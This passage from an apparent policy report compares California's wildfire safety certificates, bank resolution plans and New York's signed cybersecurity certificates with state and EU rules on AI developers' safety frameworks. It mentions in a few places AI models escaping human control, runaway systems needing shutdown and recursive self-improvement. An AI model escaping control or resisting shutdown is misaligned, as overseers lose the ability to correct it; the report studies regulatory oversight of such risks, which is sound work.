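The office nevertheless gave all three plans a "conditional approval", a term that doesn't appear in the statute on wildfire plans. It told the utilities to file further plans that fixed the deficiencies, found all three further plans insufficient, and still issued the certificates. The office's director told the auditor that a conditional approval counted as approval under state law, and that the approvals had never depended on the office's analysis of the further plans.

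Oldham's standard might not have helped here, because none of the three utilities had a demonstrated best practice for the others to match. The office instead judged whether each plan was appropriate for that utility at that time, and looked for progress the next year. The office can always reach a decision this way, but a utility that starts far behind can pass every year while remaining well behind the others.

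PG&E received its 2020 certificate after a court-appointed monitor had raised serious concerns about its work. The monitor reported in October 2020 that PG&E had done most of the previous year's extra tree-trimming in relatively low-risk parts of its high-threat areas, and that it hadn't done any of its planned enhanced inspections of transmission structures in the highest-threat areas. The office mentioned the concerns in the letter granting the certificate, but a utility's neglect of an earlier plan was not a legal ground for refusing one.

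In its next plan, PG&E promised to "harden" 180 miles of power line in 2021, for example by covering bare wires, with 80% of the work in priority areas. By November it had hardened 168 miles, but the monitor found that only 36.5 of those miles, or 22%, were in areas of high wildfire risk.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because PG&E's priority areas also included places where it was rebuilding after fires or trying to reduce safety shutoffs. To reach 80% of the 168 miles, it would have needed about 98 of them to be in those other places. That is possible, so PG&E may have come closer to its promise than it appears, while doing little where fires were most likely.

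The auditor concluded that a plan has to specify what work a utility will do and where, or nobody can later determine whether the utility did it. An AI developer's plan would similarly need to specify which models the developer will test, for which dangers and in what order. Otherwise, a developer that promised 180 safety tests could run most of them on low-risk models.

### A verdict after the certificate expired

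The auditor set out the timeline for one utility's 2020 plan and the certificate that relied on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The utility submits its plan for 2020 |
| June 2020 | The office approves the plan |
| July 2020 | The utility applies for a certificate |
| January 2021 | The office issues the certificate |
| March 2021 | The utility reports on how well it followed the plan |
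| January 2022 | The certificate expires |
| September 2022 | The office's own verdict on the utility's compliance is due |

The verdict was due about 20 months after the end of the year it covered and eight months after the certificate expired. When the auditor reported in March 2022, the office had reviewed nine applications for certificates but hadn't completed its first full assessment of whether a utility had followed its plan. It had done 15 other audits and evaluations of utilities' work.

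The law required a utility to be carrying out its current plan, but the office checked this only in a limited way. The director argued that a utility must have the whole calendar year to do the work and should not be expected to finish a quarter of it every three months. That is fair, but it means the office had to decide on the certificate before it could know whether the utility had done the work it had planned.

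The safety culture assessments also arrive late. The office issued Southern California Edison's assessment for 2024 on 24 December 2025, according to a progress report by the company.

A similar delay would do more damage in AI, because a power line changes little in 20 months, while a developer would probably have replaced the models the verdict covered. An AI regulator could randomly re-check developers' claims in the weeks before renewal, so that the results arrived in time to affect the decision, and leave the full audit for later.

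### The office's defence

The auditor recommended that the Legislature allow a utility to get a certificate only if the office had found, in its most recently completed assessment, that the utility had substantially carried out its plan.

The office objected that the auditor had misunderstood the purpose of the certificates. It said the Legislature had designed them to encourage investment in safety, not as "a backward-looking mark of approval" or a reward to withhold as punishment. It added that the assessment would cover work from two or three years earlier and might have little to do with the utility's current strategy. Withholding certificates as punishment could also raise utilities' borrowing costs for the improvements the state wanted.

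It similarly argued that the office might have had to reject wildfire plans for years if it had insisted on excellent risk models from the start. Without an approved plan, a utility has made no promises that the state can enforce.

The auditor replied that a purely forward-looking certificate doesn't make a utility do the work, and that adding an eighth condition wouldn't make the certificate a punishment. The office had also pointed out that it could refer a failing utility to the CPUC for penalties. But as of November 2021, the CPUC hadn't fined a utility for any violation found in its audits, although its staff had been able to do so since 2014. In 2021 it fined one utility $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 violations of a pole-inspection rule, but it issued no fine after a 2020 audit found about 2,400 similar violations.

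Penalties after fires can also be slow and small. In March 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission fined Edison $2.2 million over the Fairview fire, two and a half years after the investigation began (*Citation Issued Pursuant to Decision 16-09-055*, 2025).

The office was right that the law gave it no power to refuse a certificate over past failures. Its policy argument is weaker, because lenders and the public have good reason to doubt a utility's new promises if it didn't keep its last ones. Old assessments were a real problem, but the office could have fixed it by assessing faster.

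The office could also point to some progress. PG&E introduced equipment settings that cut off power faster when something touched a line, and credited them with about 46% fewer ignitions in high-threat areas than the average of the previous three years. However, nothing connects that improvement to the certificate, and the settings also caused nearly 600 unplanned outages within about four months. The outages affected more than 650,000 customers, some of whom may have relied on electric medical equipment.

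The Legislature hadn't acted on the recommendation by October 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses* (2022). The law in force in January 2026 still didn't include the condition.

In 2021 the office began requiring utilities to fix "critical issues" before it would approve their plans, and it sent PG&E's plan back because of gaps in the information about the utility's risk model. It approved the revised plan that September, even though PG&E still hadn't shown that it was replacing and hardening the right lines first. Two months later, the monitor published the 36.5-mile figure.

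An AI regulator would probably be tempted to issue conditional approvals in its first year, when few developers would have strong plans for all five harm categories. This could be reasonable if developers faced consequences for not meeting the conditions. For example, a provisional certificate might expire after 90 days unless the regulator had confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem.

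### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. Edison, whose towers stand where the fire began, held a valid certificate from the previous October. The office had set out the requirements for certificates two months before that (*Energy Safety Adopts 2024 Safety Certification Guidelines*, 2024).

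Southern California Edison told the office in its quarterly report that all 53 objectives in its wildfire plan were "on track" as of 31 December 2024, a week before the fire.

Edison's maintenance records for the same date, however, showed 94 open work orders along the three transmission lines that investigators were examining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power lines near the Eaton fire needed ‘ignition risk’ repairs, records show* (2025). The newspaper's *Edison towers in the Altadena fire zone had known ‘ignition risk’* (2025) reported that two orders near the suspected towers were labeled "Ignition Risk". Edison replied that both should have had a lower priority, because a state rule on clearing vegetation didn't apply to them.

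Both records could be accurate, because the certificate didn't depend on finishing any particular repair. A company can meet broad objectives for a network of thousands of miles while repairs go undone on a few old lines. Edison spent heavily on making its smaller lines safer but fell behind on transmission work and inspections it had told regulators it planned, according to a Los Angeles Times article that ArcaMax republished in December 2025.

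Investigators took 18 months to reach the official finding that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison tower had started the Eaton fire (County of Los Angeles Fire Department, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports*, 4 August 2026). The department redacted the reports because the district attorney was still reviewing the evidence. Pedro Pizarro, who runs Edison's parent company, responded that the exact way the fire started might never be known (Stone, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*, 2026).

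Unused equipment is easy to leave out of a wildfire plan, but it can still start a fire. In December 2025 the office ordered Edison to identify the fire risks on its unused transmission lines, including 355 miles in areas of high fire risk, according to Briefly's *California regulators order Edison to look for fire risks*, a summary of a news report. Whether a line is called abandoned matters because state rules require utilities to remove abandoned lines. In *Edison Sets the Record Straight With the Los Angeles Times*, Edison International accused the newspaper of misusing the terms "abandoned" and "idle".

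A protection plan for AI could have a similar gap if it covered only the models a developer was selling. It would also need to cover older models and experimental ones inside the company.

In March 2026 the office published its audit of Edison's 2024 vegetation work, *Energy Safety Releases Southern California Edison’s 2024 Vegetation Management Audit Report* (2026). Edison had improved on 12 of 13 initiatives, and the one remaining deficiency was open work orders. It isn't clear whether any of these were near the suspected towers. The audit came out nearly 15 months after the end of the year it covered and more than 14 months after the fire.

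The fire shows that a company can meet the conditions for a certificate while it is behind on repairs that the company itself has recorded as fire risks. It doesn't prove that a stricter certificate would have saved Altadena, because a utility can do everything on its list and still start a fire in extreme wind.

### The rules since the fire

In September 2025, lawmakers passed Senate Bill 254 (SB 254), much of which concerns money. It created an $18 billion Continuation Account to extend the Wildfire Fund, as Nossaman's *California’s Ambitious New Bill Overhauls the State’s Approach to Wildfires* (2025) explains. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 254* (2025), it also extended the charge on customers' bills for ten years and barred utilities from profiting on $6 billion of their fire prevention spending.

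Utilities now file full plans every four years instead of every three, according to Foley & Lardner's *Wildfire Mitigation Under California SB 254 and Renewable Developers*. The certificate still lasts one year, so it can be based on a plan filed several years earlier. A longer cycle may suit power lines, which take years to bury, but Oldham's requirement to update plans every year and before major expansions was better suited to AI.

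SB 254 also changed the year used to calculate the repayment cap. Once all the large utilities join the new account, the cap will depend on the utility's investment in the year the fire started, not the year the CPUC rules against it. Suppose the $20 billion in the earlier example grew by 7% a year, to about $30 billion, in the six years between the fire and the ruling. The cap would be $6 billion under the old method and $4 billion under the new one. The change makes a utility's liability easier to predict, but it also reduces the liability of a growing company.

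The current text of the law, which Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8389* dates to 19 September 2025, drops the word "safety" from the document's name and calls it a "certificate". The new name is less misleading, but the certificate is no harder to get. One condition is even slightly looser, because the current text omits the requirement that a utility be "in good standing", which appeared in the auditor's 2022 summary of the law.

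Edison received a new certificate in March 2026, as did PG&E, San Diego Gas & Electric and the much smaller Bear Valley Electric Service. *Energy Safety Issues Certificates to PG&E, SCE, SDG&E, and BVES* repeats that the certificates do not shield utilities from liability or confirm that they are following their plans. Edison's previous certificate dated from October 2024 and, if Edison applied for renewal on time, stayed valid for about 17 months. The rule that protects companies from a slow regulator can therefore also keep an out-of-date certificate in force.

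Around the middle of 2026, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety also approved changes to Edison's 2026–2028 plan and published draft guidelines on executive pay, according to announcements on its website. The law suggests, but doesn't require, that executives lose their whole bonus if their company causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone. Four of the five top executives at Edison International received higher bonuses the year before the Eaton fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters*.

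Few people seem happy with the result. The CPUC called the current system unsustainable, according to Nossaman's *Key Takeaways from the California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report* (2026). A survivor of the fire complained that a meeting on reform had dealt mainly with protecting utilities and their shareholders. Edison wants lawmakers to act sooner. DiGangi (2026), in *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*, reported in October that reform had been delayed until 2027 and that Edison faced about 2,000 lawsuits from 38,000 plaintiffs over the fire.

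Those lawsuits will delay any ruling on how much Edison's certificate helps it, because a utility applies to the CPUC only after it has paid substantially all the claims, which could take years. The investigators' finding about what started the fire will probably help anyone who wants to raise serious doubt about whether Edison acted reasonably, but it doesn't settle that question.

### Protection for following the plan

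Montana ties legal protection more directly to a utility's actions. Under a May 2025 law, utilities file wildfire plans every three years, and those that have "substantially followed" an approved plan get some protection from civil liability, according to S&P Global (2025). In California, a utility needs only a valid certificate on the day of the fire to get the presumption, and it also gets the cap unless it showed conscious or wilful disregard.

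If lawmakers offered certified AI developers similar protection, Montana's condition would be the better one to copy. A developer that wanted protection after an accident would have to show that it had followed the relevant part of its plan. This would also avoid much of the timing problem, because the regulator wouldn't have to verify every promise before each renewal. Under this condition, Edison would have had to account for its work on a few particular towers.

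Even then, a developer that followed a weak plan would keep its protection, so the quality of the original approval would matter even more. Montana's law also limits what a utility owes to other people, possibly including those who lost their homes, whereas California's certificate does not affect victims' claims. An AI law could make protection depend on following the plan, as Montana's does, but limit its effect to how the developer and an industry fund split the cost of compensation, as California's does.

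## Bank resolution plans and yearly compliance certificates

California's wildfire office approved plans that it had found seriously flawed. When American banking regulators faced a similar choice in 2016, they rejected the plans of five of the country's largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, requires large banks to file resolution plans, or "living wills", that show how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without a government rescue and without dragging down other banks. A living will assumes that the bank has already failed, so the closest equivalent in an AI developer's protection plan would be a procedure for shutting down a system that has already gone wrong.

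### How regulators review a living will

Two agencies review each plan. The Federal Reserve is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The process has five steps, which GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes along with its results:

1. The bank files its plan. Banks originally had to do this every year, but since 2019 the eight largest American banks have filed every two years and most others every three.
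2. Staff at both agencies review it. In the 2015 round, some teams each studied one bank while others followed a single issue, such as access to cash, across all of them.
3. The board of each agency decides how serious any weakness is. A "deficiency" could make the plan unworkable, while a "shortcoming" only raises doubts about it. If the boards disagree about a deficiency, it counts as a shortcoming.
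4. The bank generally has 90 days to repair a deficiency. It can leave a shortcoming until its next plan.
5. If the bank doesn't repair a deficiency, the agencies can jointly make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. After two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

The legal test is whether a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. This standard is absolute and loosely worded, so every bank can fail it at once. According to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, the FDIC's board found that none of the plans filed in 2013 by the first group of eleven banks was credible. The Federal Reserve didn't join the finding, so no sanctions could follow. Oldham's Commission couldn't have issued delay orders against a whole industry, even unanimously.

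### The rejections of 2016

In April 2016 the agencies announced their decisions on the plans the eight largest American banks had filed the previous July. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) shows that much depended on whether the two agencies agreed.

| Bank | FDIC | Federal Reserve | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Rejected | Rejected | Repair by 1 October or face possible sanctions |
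| Goldman Sachs | Rejected | Not rejected | Fix weaknesses, no joint rejection |
| Morgan Stanley | Not rejected | Rejected | Fix weaknesses, no joint rejection |
| Citigroup | Not rejected | Not rejected | Fix shortcomings |

Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time. Wells Fargo fixed its governance deficiency but not its other two. It still hadn't done enough to simplify its web of subsidiaries so that buyers could take over separate pieces, or to make sure that services shared between subsidiaries would keep running if part of the group failed.

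In December the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities and from buying any non-bank company. They gave it until 31 March 2017 to submit a revised plan. If that failed, they would also freeze its non-bank and broker-dealer businesses at their size on 30 September 2016, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). Officials said the restrictions were unrelated to the scandal then surrounding Wells Fargo's sales practices, CNN (2016) reported.

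The bank's next attempt was good enough, and the Federal Reserve (2017) announced on 24 April that the restrictions were over, 132 days after they began. The restrictions hadn't applied to Wells Fargo's existing business, so they may have cost it little. It's impossible to say whether the bank responded to the restrictions, the threat of worse ones or the embarrassment.

Less than two years before the rejection, neither agency had found a deficiency in Wells Fargo's 2014 plan. Passing one round therefore did not guarantee that the bank would pass the next. An AI regulator would need the same freedom to reject a developer it had certified the year before.

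PwC (2017) found that one bank reported spending $2 billion on resolution planning. The bank also reported devoting more than a million hours a year to it, equivalent to about 500 people working full time.

The review process was also too slow for a yearly cycle. The regulators took nine months on average to finish a review, according to GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), and one of them thought banks should ideally have another six months to act on the feedback, for a total of 15 months. The regulators gave the eight banks an extra year to submit their next full plans and later abandoned annual filing.

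### Ten years without another rejection at the largest American banks

The two agencies have jointly found only 20 deficiencies in the plans filed between 2013 and 2023. Eighteen were in the five plans they rejected in April 2016, and the other two were in a foreign bank's 2021 plan. Officials told GAO that plans had "matured" as banks fixed their problems and both sides learned what a workable plan needed.

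In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC reported no deficiencies or shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). In September they finished reviewing the plans of another 15 banks and recorded no formal deficiency in any of them, though they had doubts about whether American Express's plan would work (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026).

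Either better plans or more lenient regulators could explain this record. The early results favor better plans, because the banks had to make specific repairs and the agencies checked them. The record since then is harder to interpret, because a regulator that finds no faults for ten years may be overseeing an excellent industry or may have stopped checking carefully.

Jonathan Gould, who heads another banking regulator, the OCC, and votes on the FDIC's board, thinks the agencies still ask for too much. He voted against the American Express letter because the agencies told the bank to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it didn't, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026). In a May statement (OCC, 2026), Gould called the whole process "extralegal". The agencies first asked for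 plans, then for evidence that banks could carry them out, and then for proof that those abilities were reliable. Gould complained that they had added binding requirements through guidance and feedback letters, without advance notice or a chance to comment.

Gould's objection to the procedure is fair, but the added requirements make sense because a bank's plan isn't usable if the bank can't calculate how much cash each subsidiary needs. An AI regulator would probably also move from asking whether a developer has a shutdown procedure to asking for a demonstration. It could avoid Gould's objection by announcing the change publicly before developers wrote their next plans.

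### Silicon Valley Bank's plan

Three large regional banks failed in the spring of 2023. The best known, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), failed on 10 March, about three months after its resolution plan was due.

SVB filed its plan under a separate FDIC rule that requires insured banks to help the agency prepare to take them over. The FDIC reviews those plans alone. Dodd-Frank living wills are now generally required only of banks with more than $250 billion in assets, and SVB had $209 billion. Its failure therefore reveals little about the living wills that regulators had rejected and sent back.

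In the public part of its resolution plan, Silicon Valley Bank (2022) gave the FDIC several options, including selling the whole bank or its separate businesses, and said it believed they would allow an "efficient and orderly" resolution. Most of the information was from the end of 2021, so it was more than 14 months old when the bank failed.

The FDIC hadn't finished its first review. Plans from 21 banks had all been due on 1 December 2022, according to the FDIC (2023), which published their public sections. A regulator overseeing only a few AI developers could easily spread the deadlines over the year.

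A finished review might not have helped much, because the FDIC had almost no time to use the plan. Its model of a large bank's failure allowed about 90 days for final preparations. It learned on 9 March that SVB might fail and took the bank over the next day. It had two days' notice at Signature Bank and four at First Republic, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

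For SVB and Signature, the government had to use an emergency exception to the rule that the FDIC must choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. A buyer took over SVB's deposits and loans 16 days after the failure. The sale was fairly close to one of the options in SVB's plan, but it wasn't the orderly process the bank had described.

The inspector general concluded that the FDIC's readiness for such failures was "not sufficiently mature". The agency had too few trained people and inadequate technology, its divisions didn't coordinate well, and it hadn't run enough exercises. A better plan from SVB wouldn't have fixed these weaknesses in the agency's own preparation.

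People have drawn opposite lessons from the unread plans. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called in *The Banking Agencies Must Strengthen Resolution Planning* for regulators to work more closely with banks throughout the process. An American Banker opinion piece, *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*, suggested that the FDIC had fallen behind partly because it collected too much information.

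The FDIC has moved towards the second view. Its chairman, Travis Hill, said banks had been writing "lengthy narrative plans" instead of supplying the key facts the agency needs, S&P Global reported. In June 2026 the agency proposed cutting more than half the required content. It would also stop publishing part of each plan and stop judging whether the plans are credible, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions*. These changes would apply to the separate plans for insured banks, not to Dodd-Frank living wills.

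Shorter plans seem sensible for an emergency. A regulator trying to stop a runaway AI system would want to know who can shut it down, where it is running and what else depends on it, and a long essay on governance would get in the way. But those facts can be wrong, so it is less clear why the FDIC should give up judging whether a plan would work. An AI regulator shouldn't expect more warning than the FDIC had, since the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days.

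None of the eight largest American banks has failed since they started filing living wills, so nobody knows how well those plans would work. Gould expects that a failure would "almost certainly not" go according to plan.

### New York's signed certificates

New York's method for cybersecurity takes much less work. Its Department of Financial Services, which also has a role under the state's RAISE Act on AI, regulates thousands of banks, insurers and other firms. Since 2018 it has required most of them to certify every year that they followed its cybersecurity rules in the previous calendar year. Each firm judges its own compliance, and the department doesn't have to approve the certification but can investigate later.

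At first, the chair of the firm's board or a senior officer signed the certificate. Since the department amended the rules in November 2023, two people have had to sign: the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer, or whoever runs cybersecurity if it has no such officer. They must base the certificate on evidence, and the firm must keep the records for five years. A firm that materially failed to comply must instead file an acknowledgement that lists the rules it didn't meet and gives a timetable for fixing the problems.

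National Securities Corporation, a broker also licensed to sell insurance in New York, certified its compliance for 2019. The department later found that hackers had broken into the company's systems four times between 2018 and 2020, and that it had failed to report two of the breaches. The company also hadn't fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The rules allowed an equally secure alternative if the company's security officer approved it in writing, but the officer hadn't done so. The certificate was therefore false, and in April 2021 the company agreed to pay a $3 million penalty for this and its other violations.

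The signed certificate didn't prevent the breaches, and the department established that it was false only after hackers had got in. But the certificate made the case easier to prove, because the company had made a definite statement about a rule that was fairly easy to check. A chief executive can find out whether every remote login needs a second proof of identity, but would find it much harder to certify honestly that "humans remain in effective control" of an AI system.

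Signed certificates would therefore work best for the concrete parts of a protection plan, such as whether a developer ran its monthly shutdown drills. They can't replace a review of whether those drills are any good. New York's acknowledgement form is also worth copying, since it lets an honest company report truthfully that it has fallen short.

### Why the bank regulators could say no

In 2014, the FDIC wanted to reject eleven resolution plans, but the Federal Reserve didn't. In 2016, the two agencies agreed to reject five. They already had experts and a range of sanctions in 2014, so these can't fully explain the later agreement. But by 2016 they had told the banks much more precisely what they wanted.

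The first plans, submitted in July 2012, had significant gaps. The agencies responded in April 2013 with a list of five obstacles that each bank had to address. In August 2014, after the second round of plans, they wrote to each bank about its own weaknesses and warned that they might reject its next plan if it didn't show clear progress. They issued more guidance in February 2015, so by July 2015 the banks had had repeated notice of the problems they needed to fix.

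The criteria were not completely public, though. GAO complained on 12 April 2016 that the agencies had never disclosed how they decided whether a plan was credible. The agencies published their framework the next day, along with the rejections. Until then, the banks had known what to work on but not exactly how good their plans had to be. Oldham's timetable could have given developers even less guidance, because they might have had to file their first plans before the Commission opened.

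Reviewing the plans probably required expert staff, because someone had to know enough about Wells Fargo's subsidiaries to recognise that the fixes to its plan were inadequate. The FDIC helped make such judgements about the largest banks but couldn't finish reviewing SVB's plan in three months, which suggests that expertise is of little use without enough people.

Modest sanctions also made it easier to reject plans. The agencies would have hesitated to reject JPMorgan's plan if that had meant closing the bank, but the banks got several months to fix their plans, and Wells Fargo, which missed the deadline, faced a limited ban on expansion. Refusing a power company its wildfire certificate is a far more drastic step. Oldham's delay orders were closer to the banking model, but a developer could have waited for them to expire without fixing the problem, which Wells Fargo couldn't do because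 its restrictions had no end date.

The agencies took three rounds of plans and almost four years to issue their first joint rejections. If an AI regulator took that long, it would be judging systems several generations newer than those in the first plans. It could save some of that time by publishing detailed criteria before the first filing and asking for corrections within weeks instead of waiting for the next annual plan.

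## Safety plans AI developers already publish, and what reviewers found

Large AI developers already have to publish safety plans, but no American agency can send back a weak one the way bank regulators sent back Wells Fargo's plan. California can fine a developer for not publishing a plan or for breaking it, but not for promising too little. European officials have more power, but less of what they read is public.

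### Three state laws

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Their frontier AI frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident by assisting with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes on its own or escaping human control. The companies must publish a report on these risks with each new model. Every three months, they send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

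METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in a guide for developers' staff that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. Breaking one can cost a company up to $1 million. But the law sets no minimum for what a company must commit to. California State Assembly staff noted in their analysis that an earlier draft of the law did not prescribe "any particular standards" for the plans.

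Suppose Alder promises to test its shutdown procedure every month and misses two months, while Birch promises to test "as appropriate" and never does. Alder could be fined under SB 53 for breaking its framework, but Birch probably hasn't broken its own. Oldham's scheme would have handled this better, because the Commission could have held Birch to Alder's practice. It also allowed far larger penalties, up to 15% of California revenue for a material violation of a plan, whereas SB 53's $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers.

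Nobody routinely checks whether a company follows its framework, either. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Supporters see SB 53 as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The evidence can then inform later laws.

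That is a reasonable plan when nobody knows which rules would work, but it depends on the state getting the evidence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Much of what the public knows about that summer's incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

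New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It doesn't require an audit.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every year, as with Oldham's annual certificate, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners, its addresses and its contacts. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company required to file.

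The more important duties start a year later, on 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that each large developer must then publish a framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its framework and published the required reports. METR notes that the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. An auditor could therefore find Birch fully compliant with its promise to test "as appropriate".

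Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes independence rules under which the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. State officials receive a redacted copy of the audit and must ask to see more. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, since traditional auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

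### The European code

The EU's AI Act covers more models, since its usual threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. Its Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. They send their frameworks and a report on each new model to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

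The model report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, which officials can then dispute. An American framework need not include such a justification. Signatories must also use outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release.

New models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one are exempt, so minor updates don't have to be re-examined. But the standard is relative, so if the earlier evaluation missed a danger, the new model may have the same danger and not get another outside check.

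A developer can release a model without approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Meta declined to sign the Code and must show that it complies in another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes official guidelines suggesting that a company that hasn't signed can compare its own measures with those in the Code, and should expect more requests for information. The Code therefore works much like Oldham's safe harbours, because a developer can use the listed methods or prove that its own are good enough.

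Competitors can copy less from European reports because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. In America, competitors can read the whole framework apart from redactions, but no official has judged whether it is any good.

| Rules | Who receives the plan | Can anyone reject it? | What does the review cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public | Not for being weak, but the state can seek fines for missing documents or broken commitments | No audit required |
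| New York, RAISE Act | The public, from 2027 | Much as in California | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The public and a hired auditor, from 2028 | Not for being weak, but the state can seek fines for violations | Procedure |
| EU Code of Practice | The European AI Office | Not before release, but the Commission can later demand changes or a withdrawal | Procedure and safety |

None of these rules requires a plan for job losses or concentration of power. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps with Oldham's category on threats to democracy. A commission that tried to build his list from existing legal filings would therefore find plenty on cyberattacks and almost nothing on job losses.

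### Two earlier bills

Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had already proposed certification for AI in Senate bill 3312, introduced in November 2023. The bill, which never became law, would have had the Commerce Department set testing standards for AI systems with the most serious effects, such as those that control critical infrastructure. Companies would then have certified their own compliance. This was closer to New York's signed cybersecurity certificates than to Oldham's scheme, since it relied on a government standard and didn't compare companies with one another.

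California came closer in 2024, when lawmakers passed SB 1047. According to LegiPlex, the bill would have required a yearly third-party audit from January 2026 and let the Attorney General demand the unredacted report. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

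Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and that smaller models could be just as dangerous (quoted in Route Fifty, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, 2025). The objection about basic functions is weaker if a bill targets only catastrophic risks, but the one about smaller models still applies to every law that uses computing power as its threshold.

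SB 53 was a narrower replacement for SB 1047. To reduce opposition, lawmakers dropped the independent audits that an early version would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly. If SB 1047 had become law, regulators would already have a first round of audits to learn from. The first audits will now probably come from Illinois in 2028.

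### The rush to appoint auditors

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that would bring in auditors sooner. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. Oldham's timetable for the first plans had a similar problem.

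California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes both as part of a growing set of state rules. The register isn't due until January 2029, a year after audits become compulsory in Illinois. The laws' definition of a "covered" audit is also mainly about procedure. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both define it as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

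A software trade group opposed the bills because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

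By November, California Governor Newsom's administration was recommending much of what he had vetoed two years earlier, including mandatory outside oversight and shutdown powers. Newsom now wants independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. He also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

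Lawmakers introduced similar bills on 7 December, for the session that begins in earnest in January 2027. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state's emergency office could issue emergency orders. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would include a company with no revenue, which could have avoided almost all of Oldham's largest fines.

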